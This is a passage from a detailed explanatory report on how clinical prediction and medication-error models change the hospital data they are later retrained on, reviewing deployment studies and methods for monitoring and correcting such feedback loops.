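Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ how sharply the error grows as the parameters move away from their best values. If the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most that ratio times its previous value. If the toy rule's models minimise squared error, the ratio is 0.6 when *k* is 1.5, and the distance from the stable score of 0.25 shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09 and then to 0.054. When *k* is 2.5, the ratio is 1 and the guarantee fails. A self-consistent score still exists at 0.20, but retraining from 0.40 never reaches it.

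The theorem assumes that the training error has a single well-defined minimum, which is generally not true for large neural networks. When predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem.

The theory also separates two ways for a model to become more accurate. It can learn to predict outcomes better, or it can steer them towards its predictions. A model that predicts the risk of death does the second if patients die because it predicted they would. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that even a model that nobody retrains can do this. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from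 it. In a hospital, the warnings that change care the most may therefore also leave the least evidence of what would have happened without them.

Both loops can occur with medication errors, although the label is usually a pharmacist's correction rather than a death. The data can change in at least four ways, which do not all push the next model in the same direction. The numbers in the following examples are invented unless they refer to a named hospital or study.

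### Prevented errors disappear from the record

If an alert leads a prescriber to correct a dose before confirming the order, the record contains an ordinary prescription. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes more generally how an intervention can prevent the event that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

Suppose that doctors write 1,000 orders for patients with failing kidneys and get the dose wrong in 100 of them. Alerts from an existing model prompt the doctors to correct 80 of the errors, and pharmacists catch the other 20. A new model that learns from the pharmacists' corrections would estimate the risk of error at 2% instead of 10%. It would tend to underestimate the risk of the kinds of errors that the older model caught.

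The 2% estimate is correct only while the old alerts stay on, because doctors made the 80 corrections in response to them. If the new model replaces those alerts and flags only orders with a risk above 5%, it will not flag these orders, and all 100 errors will reach the pharmacists. A third model trained on the resulting data would estimate the risk at 10% and alert doctors again, much as the scores alternate in the toy rule.

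This loop arises only if the alerts are right, doctors act on them before anyone records an error, and the training data leave out both the alert and the abandoned order, as the Boston records do. Where doctors override nearly every alert, few errors disappear this way. Even the acceptances in an alert log may be misleading, because doctors in the Seoul emergency department soon re-entered most of the orders they had withdrawn.

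Preventing errors can help an outlier detector find the remaining ones, even though it hides errors from a model trained on labels. In the earlier example, 60% of patients with failing kidneys wrongly got the full dose of a drug, so that dose scored only 0.4. If a written rule cut that share to 10%, a detector trained on the new records would score the full dose at 0.9 and could begin to flag it.

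### Flagged orders get more checks

If the system sends its warnings to a pharmacist instead of the prescriber, the pharmacist's correction becomes a label, and the error stays in the record. But staff may then check flagged orders more thoroughly than others. They would find more errors there, while missed errors elsewhere would enter the training data as correct orders. The next model would then overestimate the risk in the areas the previous model flagged, relative to the rest of the hospital.

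The best-known analysis of this problem is about policing. According to Adam and colleagues, Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that if a city counts only the crime its police discover, and sends them where they have discovered the most, all the police eventually end up in the area with the higher crime rate, even if the difference is tiny.

The same could happen to pharmacists' time. Suppose that one ward makes 11 errors per 1,000 orders and another makes 10. Pharmacists divide their checks equally at first, then in proportion to the errors they found in the previous round. The first ward gets 52% of the checks in the second round and about 92% after 25 rounds. By then, pharmacists would be recording about 12 times as many errors on the first ward, although its true error rate is only 10% higher.

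Adam and colleagues caution that the policing result does not carry over directly to clinical models, which use details about each patient instead of one rate for each area. The medication loop arises only if staff can check a limited number of orders, the model helps choose which ones, and the training data treat unchecked orders as correct. It should be weaker in American hospitals, where pharmacists review nearly every order, than in hospitals that check only a selection. But American pharmacists might still review flagged orders more carefully than others. Errors discovered without a check, such as those that visibly harm a patient, would partly correct the bias.

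Pharmacists can also add false labels if they defer to the software. If pharmacists in the South Korean test had wrongly corrected one in ten of the 76 sound prescriptions that the system flagged, they would have added about 8 false errors to the 12 real ones. This case is closer to Adam and colleagues' simulation, in which the model's false alarms become labels. Because real errors are rare, even a little automation bias could make a large share of the error labels false.

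### Prescribers conform to the model

Doctors may also change an order that was unusual but right, either because an alert persuades them or because they expect one. This matters most for outlier detectors such as MedAware. As unusual orders disappear from the data, the range of orders the model treats as normal narrows. The next version then flags some legitimate exceptions that the first version would have accepted.

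This could build up in the Kyushu models, which are designed to treat about 1% of past prescriptions as abnormal. Suppose that doctors replaced every flagged dose with an ordinary one, and that the hospital retrained the model each year on the latest prescriptions. Even if the first round had removed every real mistake, the model would still place about 1% of the remaining prescriptions outside its boundary. Each version would flag a further 1% of the orders that doctors originally wanted to write, and the tenth would flag about 10% of them.

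Other software can narrow the data in the same way. If a written rule had already lowered Kyushu's deliberately high doses of phenobarbital, a model trained on the resulting data would probably have treated such doses as abnormal.

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem, which they call the reinforcement of outmoded practice. If regulators withdraw a drug for safety reasons, a hospital can rewrite a rule at once, but a learned model has no past data on the replacement. An outlier detector might flag the replacement as unusual. Any doctor who heeded that alert would delay the build-up of records that could correct the model.

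Conformity can distort the next model only if doctors follow wrong alerts often enough to change the overall pattern of orders and the hospital retrains on recent orders. At the rates seen so far, the effect is probably slow. On the MedAware ward at Sheba, doctors changed 0.17% of prescriptions after an alert, and many of those changes were presumably improvements. But a treatment for a rare disease may account for only a few orders a year, so a handful of unnecessary changes could make it disappear from the data.

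### Staff work around the alerts

Finally, staff can keep the treatment the same but change how they enter it. A doctor could split a large dose into two orders that are each below the limit, enter the drug as free text that the software doesn't check, or choose a diagnosis that makes the drug look suitable. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe how patients might similarly exaggerate their symptoms to be rated "high-risk" if they know that this rating brings extra follow-up after leaving hospital. Researchers call it strategic classification when people adjust the information a model uses to get the result they want.

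MedGuard's suggestions can very easily change patient records, because doctors can add a suggested diagnosis with a click. Suppose a doctor picks the wrong drug and accepts the suggested diagnosis to make the alert go away. If the developers later rebuilt the table of acceptable drug-diagnosis pairs from those records, the wrong prescription would count as evidence that the drug and the diagnosis belong together, even though the software itself had suggested the diagnosis.

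The direction of the bias depends on whether anyone later notices the error. If nobody does, the next model underestimates the risk of orders that were split, or given a convenient diagnosis, to avoid an alert. If pharmacists regularly catch these orders, the model learns to treat split orders and those diagnoses as warning signs. It might then flag a dose that another doctor had split for a good reason, and staff might look for a different way around the alert.

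Staff have reason to work around an alert only if they can tell what triggers it and can avoid it more easily than they can override it. Most alerts are easy to override, so the risk of workarounds should be greatest for alerts that doctors cannot override, such as the mandatory ones in Shanghai, which stopped 97% of the prescriptions they applied to. That figure would be just as high if some doctors had then entered the same treatment in a form that the rule did not cover.

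## What has happened in hospitals that deployed these models?

An alert can change outcomes in the records only if it changes care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* separates how often an alert leads to treatment that the patient would not otherwise have had from how often that treatment prevents the bad outcome. If *a* and *e* are those two probabilities and *s* is the model's sensitivity, the share of bad outcomes that disappears from the records is

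$$s\times a\times e$$

If a model flags 70% of the patients who would deteriorate, 30% of those alerts lead to extra treatment, and the treatment works a third of the time, the system prevents 7% of the bad outcomes. If clinicians ignore every alert, it prevents none. So a trial that measures whether a system saves lives also gives a rough idea of how much it changes the outcome labels.

### Do the alerts change care and outcomes?

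In a 2026 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic's record software, at 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey group. The system recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When a score passes 60, the software alerts the hospital's rapid response team, whose critical care specialists can go to the bedside.

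Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. The later patients therefore seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with, and adjustment can correct only for differences that the records capture. The group also trained its staff, and it was still finishing its move to Epic's software when it began validating the index in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality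 with Epic predictive tool*. One of the study's senior authors credited "the partnership around the algorithm" for the benefit.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. After adjustment, there were about 3.3 fewer deaths and 12.2 more rapid response calls per 100 stays. If the extra calls were the only cause, one death was prevented for every three or four calls. That would be a surprisingly large benefit from calls that didn't significantly increase transfers to intensive care.

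The definition of "high-risk" could also have inflated the measured benefit, because it depends on the score. If the training led nurses to record vital signs more often, the score had more chances to pass 60. Patients who were only briefly unwell would then have joined the high-risk group and lowered its death rate, even if nobody's outcome had changed.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of the same index at a single academic hospital, had a better design. It covered 9,938 patients in 2021 and 2022 and used regression discontinuity, which in effect compares patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost alike except for the alert. The alerts, together with a routine for nurses and physicians to respond jointly, reduced the share of patients who had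 a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies best to patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest.

Rapid response calls became more common in New Jersey because the software alerted the team directly. At the academic hospital, these calls were part of the outcome that the alerts reduced. If each hospital trained a new model to predict the calls, the New Jersey model would probably overestimate the risk, and the academic hospital's model might underestimate it. So the direction of label contamination can depend on who receives the alert, even when the score is the same.

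St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, its own early-warning system, on its general medicine wards in October 2020. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated it in a controlled but non-randomised study. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, they used 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to other medical units that had no alerts. Such a design can estimate the effect as

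$$(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{alerts}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{no alerts}}$$

which removes any change that affected both groups equally. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths on the general medicine wards fell by 26%. The comparison units matter here because CHARTwatch arrived during the pandemic. They would not correct for a change that affected general medicine more, such as a larger share of the COVID-19 patients.

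The best evidence that a learned warning system can save lives comes from the CONCERN trial, which Rossetti (2024) describes in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. The system estimates risk from what nurses enter in the record. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Amusa and colleagues give the reduction as 35.6%, presumably after adjustment, since the raw rates differ by 42%.

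If that result is right, more than a third of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred are missing from those units' records. A model retrained on those records would learn from heavily altered labels. The inputs could also change, because a nurse who sees a warning may check the patient more often and write more, which could raise the score further.

Other systems have had no measurable effect. Amusa and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of 85,322 patients at two Duke hospitals, where software sent alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, a simple score that doesn't use AI. The software produced 175,357 alerts, more than 100 in a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Transfers to intensive care and deaths did not change significantly. Amusa and colleagues also list a stepped-wedge trial, which introduced a digital early-warning system at different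 sites at different times. The system had no effect on intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths over 12 months.

Edelson (2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital visits and found the National Early Warning Score significantly more accurate than the Epic Deterioration Index. Yet the Epic index appeared to help in New Jersey, so poor accuracy does not explain Duke's result. The number of alerts and the staff's ability to respond to them probably mattered more, though neither hospital group ran a randomised trial.

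*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that the evidence on whether sepsis models reduce deaths still comes from non-randomised studies. One of them found 18.7% fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than among those whose clinicians did not. But clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway.

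Amusa and colleagues report that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, after the University of California, San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. Label contamination can make a model look better as well as worse, and it could produce a drop like this without saving anyone. Suppose that 11 of 100 sepsis patients die, and that alerts then lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in 20 more patients who are only mildly ill and all survive. The death rate falls from 11% to 9.2%, which is also a drop of 17%. There is no sign that this happened in San Diego, where the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and for longer-term trends.

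Older warning systems can also distort the evaluation of new ones. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that researchers can get paradoxical results if they test a new model on past records without accounting for the warnings staff were already receiving.

### How much did CHARTwatch contaminate its labels?

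Only the Toronto team appears to have used observations of a working system to estimate label contamination. Colacci and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 alerts, agreed with 30 others and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next, such as examining the patient, ordering tests or starting treatment.

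The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions. The key assumption was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that prevent the outcome, which is *a* × *e* in the formula above. Of the rates they simulated, 10% best matched what they had observed. They used this rate to estimate, as mentioned earlier, that each retraining would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%.

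Only the surveys and chart reviews were measurements. The loss of accuracy comes from a simulation. The work appears to have been published only as a conference poster, and the sample was small. Even if all 100 alerts were used in the estimate, an observed rate of 10% would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 26% fall in unanticipated deaths. An effective intervention rate of 10% would prevent only 7% of bad outcomes at the 70% sensitivity the team assumed in this part of the simulation. Preventing 26% would take a rate of about 37%. CHARTwatch may prevent deaths more often than other kinds of deterioration, the chart reviews may have missed some of its benefit, or something else may have lowered the death rate. If the alerts did prevent a quarter of these deaths, they have changed the labels much more than in the simulation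 with a 10% rate.

A low rate has little effect on AUC because it hardly changes the order in which the next model ranks patients. Suppose that the system alerts for every patient with a risk above 20%, and that a share *q* of correct alerts prevent the outcome. A flagged patient with a true risk *r* then has a recorded risk of

$$r\,(1-q)$$

while the risk of unflagged patients stays the same. If *q* is 10%, a flagged patient with a true risk of 21% has a recorded risk of 18.9% and drops below an unflagged patient at 19.5%. But this can happen only to flagged patients with a true risk of less than about 22%. If *q* is 50%, it can happen to anyone between 20% and 40%.

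### Why did another simulation find severe damage?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, reached a much more alarming conclusion from the records of 130,000 patients in Boston and New York. For their main retraining test, they divided records of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its use in the next by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records, reset its threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%, and repeated the process.

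Even at 5%, the lowest effective intervention rate tested, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the false positive rate from 56% to 73%. In the version published in 2023, the retrained model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (one minus the false positive rate), according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

A likely reason this result is so much worse than Toronto's is that Vaid and colleagues assumed clinicians would neglect patients the model did not flag, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have survived would die as a result. Colacci and colleagues did not report varying neglect. Adherence and effectiveness cannot explain the difference, because the 5% rate is half of the one that best matched CHARTwatch.

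That 1% can matter more than all the prevented deaths. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 intensive care patients would die, roughly the death rate in Adam and colleagues' data from the same hospital. At 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 56%, the model flags 900 of the deaths and leaves 3,960 survivors unflagged. An effective intervention rate of 5% prevents 45 deaths, and 1% neglect causes about 40. The table shows what happens when the hospital lowers the threshold to restore 90% sensitivity on the new records, assuming that the model's ranking stays the same and that the deaths it missed are spread evenly among the unflagged patients.

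| | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | False positive rate after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 900 | 100 | 56% |
| Prevention only | 855 | 100 | 58% |
| Prevention and neglect | 855 | 140 | 69% |

Prevention barely changes the false positive rate, but the neglected patients raise it a lot because they look healthy in the records, and the model has to flag many other healthy-looking patients to catch them. The example probably exaggerates this effect somewhat, since in practice most missed deaths would have scores near the threshold.

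The simulation's results follow a similar pattern. Averaged over all the retrainings, the false positive rate was 40% when the model had no effect on care, 52% at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 59% at 50%. It rose by 12 percentage points between the first two settings and by only 7 between the last two. Neglect could produce such a jump at the start, because Vaid and colleagues kept it at 1% whatever the intervention rate. However, it cannot be the whole explanation, because they write that retraining damages a model even without neglect.

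In the worked example, the model prevents 45 deaths and causes 40, so it does almost no good overall, and a hospital that noticed would switch it off. The severe decline at the lowest rate is therefore weak evidence about systems that help patients. The results at higher rates are more relevant to a system as effective as CONCERN appears to be.

Vaid and colleagues also tested whether one model can damage another's labels. They simulated a model in New York that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the kidney model changed the labels for only 18 of those 404 deaths, but the new model's false positive rate rose from 37% to 42%. At 50%, it changed 185 labels and the false positive rate rose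 to 46%. The new model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst.

The damage was smaller than in the retraining test, but a hospital could more easily overlook it. The team that builds a model to predict deaths may not know that a kidney model affected the records, and models for sepsis or pneumonia could each prevent further deaths that the same data would otherwise have included.

Two models can interfere with each other even if nobody retrains them. When a clinician acts on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. In the simulation, when clinicians acted on 10% of correct predictions, 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions became out of date. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. Software that recalculates its scores every few minutes should largely avoid this problem if someone has recorded the patient's new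 condition.

### Do clinicians carry the lesson over to other patients?

In both simulations, contamination results from predictions about individual patients. But a doctor who has seen the same alert many times may change how they treat all patients. Patients without alerts would then no longer show what care would have been like without the software.

Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues looked for this effect in four hospitals of one American health system (*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, 2023). Their trial included 5,060 adults with acute kidney injury who were taking at least one of three types of drug that might make it worse: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The software alerted clinicians to the injury and the drug for a randomly chosen half of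 the patients. The same clinician could treat patients in both halves.

Within 24 hours, clinicians had stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of the others. The main outcome (worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). Patients on proton pump inhibitors seemed to benefit, with rates of 27% with alerts and 31% without, but stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that benefit. In the same group's two earlier randomised trials, kidney alerts that gave information without specific recommendations had not improved patients' outcomes either.

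If clinicians had applied what they learned from the alerts to patients without alerts, the two halves of the trial should have become more alike over time. Wilson and colleagues tested whether the alerts' effect shrank the longer a hospital had used them, and whether it was smaller for clinicians who had already seen more of them. Neither pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.51 and p = 0.48).

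This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The alerts raised the share of patients whose drugs were stopped by only about five percentage points, so even if a third of that effect had carried over, the researchers would have had to detect a change of less than two points. They had also planned to compare patients without alerts to similar patients from before the trial, but the pandemic made that comparison much less useful because patients had become much sicker. The main outcome occurred in 16.8% of the earlier patients, compared with about a quarter of those without alerts in the trial.

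Carry-over may also be stronger for other kinds of alert, if doctors learn something new from them. Many doctors already knew to stop anti-inflammatory painkillers in these patients, and did so 79% of the time without an alert, so they had little left to learn from this one.

### What is known about medication-error models?

No hospital appears to have published a measurement of how much a learned medication-error model contaminated its own training data. Few hospitals use such models, so there have been few opportunities to measure this. The New York filter for vaccine reminders retrained every day on clinicians' responses, but its developers tested its effect on vaccine orders, not on its training labels.

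The kidney trial is the closest substitute. Its alerts did not come from a learned model, but patients were randomly assigned, so the trial measured how much the alerts changed a recorded drug decision. Clinicians stopped proton pump inhibitors for 22% of patients with alerts and 17% of patients without them. A model trained on the patients with alerts to predict when doctors stop these drugs on their own would overestimate the rate by about a quarter. For anti-inflammatory painkillers, the rates were 82% and 79%, so the error would be small. The same alerts can therefore contaminate some labels much more than others. The largest relative change was for proton pump inhibitors, which doctors seldom stopped without an alert.

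However, a drug can be stopped even when ordering it was not an error. To measure how contaminated its error labels are, a hospital would also need to know how many orders were wrong before anyone saw an alert, and how many of those a pharmacist would have caught.

### What happens when software writes the records?

Software can also change the data more directly by writing part of the record. Language models now draft discharge summaries, radiology reports and consultation notes, and developers may train later models on some of this text. Richwine and colleagues found that by 2025 generative AI had become more common than predictive AI in American hospitals.

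He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens if this continues for several generations. They trained a model on real clinical text and had it write new text. They then went back to the model as it was before any medical training, trained it only on the artificial text, and repeated the process up to a fourth generation. Because each generation started from the same original model, any decline had to come from the text and not from training one model repeatedly.

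With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Rare findings disappear first in this kind of loop because a model writes about them less often than they occur, which leaves the next model even fewer examples to learn from.

The decline also occurred when the images were real. The team trained another system to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each generation of the system saw the real X-rays but learned from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that found nothing acutely wrong when the patient had a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

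Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. The paper reports that by the fourth generation, the system detected a collapsed lung in 95% of images, yet also classified 95% of images as normal. This may be because the count included reports with phrases such as "no collapsed lung". The broader loss of variety appears in several other measures and doesn't depend on this one.

Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They had to rewrite 57% of the content when the model had trained on real summaries, and about 88% in the third and fourth generations.

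These experiments differ greatly from hospital practice. Each generation of models after the first trained only on artificial text that no clinician had corrected. Much of the work used GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019. The team repeated part of it with the larger Qwen3-8B on 1,000 eye-clinic notes. That model's vocabulary grew instead of shrinking, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms for different types of glaucoma became much rarer.

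A hospital's archive also contains its older notes. If people write all the notes for ten years and software writes half of them for the next two, about 8% of the archive is artificial. In the experiments, mixing in real text slowed the decline, and larger shares helped more. With 25% real reports, though, the models kept only 43 different words, or 93 if the team first filtered out poor artificial text. Training on only the most recent records would give much less protection, as in Adam and colleagues' simulations.

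Clinicians' corrections should help even more if the hospital trains on the signed note rather than the draft. If doctors in practice rewrote drafts as heavily as the two physicians did, most of the text would be their own. Doctors in a hurry will probably change less, and an omission is easy to miss in a fluent draft.

Such an omission could also affect prediction models, even if nobody trains a language model on the notes. If a draft note leaves out a patient's pneumonia and the doctor signs it, the diagnosis may never reach the billing codes, and a model trained on those codes would learn from a record that wrongly shows no pneumonia.

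## How can a model be checked and updated after it has changed care?

A hospital would normally check a model in use by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes. Once clinicians act on the predictions, this comparison can make a harmful model look good and a helpful one look bad.

### When a good AUC hides harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour was growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better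 to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

To see what happens to the AUC, suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy lengthens life only for the second group.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
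| With the model: only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model appears to have improved because the new policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

A higher AUC is not always a bad sign, either. The paper works out the simplest case, where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment then changes for only one of the two groups, so whether the AUC rises or falls shows whether that group did better or worse.

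| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Most early-warning systems resemble the case in the last row. Nobody got the extra response before the system was introduced, and now high-risk patients do. If the response works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that switched off its model because the AUC fell might be ending a response that saved lives.

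In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial, and don't recommend it for new models. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the AUC can also move because the patients have changed. To find out whether a model helps, the researchers would randomly give some clinicians access to it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

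A calibration check would show that something had happened in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did after the change. The paper proves a more general result for the same simple setting. If a model is well calibrated on the old records and still well calibrated once treatment follows its predictions, then for each group of patients either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome, which suggests that the model did nothing useful.

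This result applies only to a model that nobody has retrained, so it doesn't cover the final model in the earlier toy rule. Calibration could also stay good by coincidence, for example if sicker patients began to arrive just as the alerts began to prevent deaths.

### Adding back the outcomes that a model prevented

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon show that a model can appear to perform badly because it has helped clinicians prevent bad outcomes. They took a published model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards and altered the records to simulate clinicians treating more and more of the flagged patients, with increasing success. The measured AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although the model's predictions never changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores were less likely than others to have a recorded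 bad outcome, in this case because the simulated treatment had saved so many of them.

If a hospital knows how many bad outcomes its model prevented, it can add them back. The corrected positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{true}}=\text{PPV}_{\text{observed}}-\frac{E}{A}$$

where *A* is the share of patients who get an alert and *E* is the model's effect on the share of all patients who suffer the outcome. *E* is negative when the model prevents outcomes, so subtracting it raises the result. Suppose that the software flags 100 of 1,000 patients and that 20 of those 100 deteriorate, an observed value of 20%. If the alerts also prevented 10 cases, *E* is −1 percentage point, *A* is 10%, and the true value is 30%. Without the alerts, 30 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated.

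The same correction applies to sensitivity. If another 10 patients deteriorated without an alert, the observed sensitivity is 20 of 30, or 67%, and the true figure is 30 of 40, or 75%.

A randomised trial can measure *E* directly. Without one, Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment the alerts are meant to prompt. For the periods before and after the model was introduced, they multiply the treatment's effect on the patients who get it by the share of patients who get it. They then subtract the "before" result from the "after" result. If the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and the model raised the share of patients treated from 5% to 10%, then *E* is −1 point, as in the example.

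The answer is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the treatment actually lowers the risk by 10 points, the model prevented half as many cases as estimated, and the true positive predictive value is 25%. Hospital records can easily produce an error of this size, because doctors often choose whom to treat for reasons that nobody writes down. The error hardly matters when the treatment is scarce, because the model then has little influence on how many patients receive it. For example, a model cannot raise the number of intensive care transfers if the unit is always full.

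The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, that its entire effect comes through the treatment, and that it makes one prediction per patient. These assumptions don't fit Epic's sepsis model well, because it keeps rescoring patients, or Sepsis Watch, because it has a dashboard. In a simulation of a million patients, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, but the simulation didn't include clinicians treating patients because of danger signs missing from the model's data, which happens every day in real care.

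### Five ways to get usable data

The correction adjusts a hospital's accuracy figures but does not repair the individual labels that a new model would learn from. The table compares five other approaches, some of which do both.

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a hold-out set | Enough patients without scores to train a model | Those patients lose any benefit | Problems in groups too small to appear in the set |
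| Hide a random share of alerts | A log of the hidden alerts | Some patients at risk get no warning | Changes in how clinicians treat everyone |
| Chart the errors among untreated patients | Records of who got treatment | Alarms may come late | The size and cause of a change, and any benefit to patients |
| Model the treatment | A record of every important reason for treating | Expert work on cause and effect | Bias from reasons that nobody recorded |
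| Drop flagged patients before retraining | A log of alerts | Most of the cases | Contamination by other software |

A hold-out set is a group of patients whose care the model deliberately does not guide. In the approach that Chislett, Aslett and colleagues describe in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), these patients can get all the usual treatments, but their doctors see no risk score. When the hospital updates the model, it trains the new version only on data from these patients.

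A hold-out set would stop the self-defeating loop in the toy rule. With *k* = 1.5, patients without a score always have a 40% risk, so each new model trained on them gives the same score of 0.40, and its warnings keep the rate of bad outcomes among everyone else at 16%. If the hospital holds out a tenth of its patients, 18.4 of every 100 patients suffer the outcome overall, compared with 25 after repeated retraining on all the records and 16 if the hospital never retrains. In this example, a hold-out set is worthwhile only if medicine or the patients are changing enough to make a model that is never retrained inaccurate.

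How a hospital chooses the set also matters. A simple random sample represents the patients best, but the same doctors would treat patients with and without scores, and might apply what they learn from the scores to everyone. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random reduces this problem and gives neighbours the same care, but a few hospitals may not represent the rest. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but attracts an unusual group, and a model trained on them may fit others badly.

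Hiding a random share of alerts applies the same idea more efficiently. If the model influences care only through alerts, patients without an alert are already unaffected, and the hospital needs extra information only about the flagged ones. In the earlier example, suppose the software flags 1,000 patients and hides 100 of the alerts. About 30 of those 100 patients would deteriorate, compared with 20 of every 100 whose alerts appeared. The rate among patients with hidden alerts estimates the true positive predictive value, and the difference between the two rates estimates the benefit of the alerts. With only 100 hidden alerts, though, the true value could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. For retraining, the hospital could combine the patients without alerts with the 100 whose alerts were hidden, counting each of those 100 ten times.

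### Watching for drift

Statistical charts can detect some problems without withholding anything. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small errors until their total is too large to be chance. The chart tracks only patients who got standard care, because no extra treatment has altered their outcomes.

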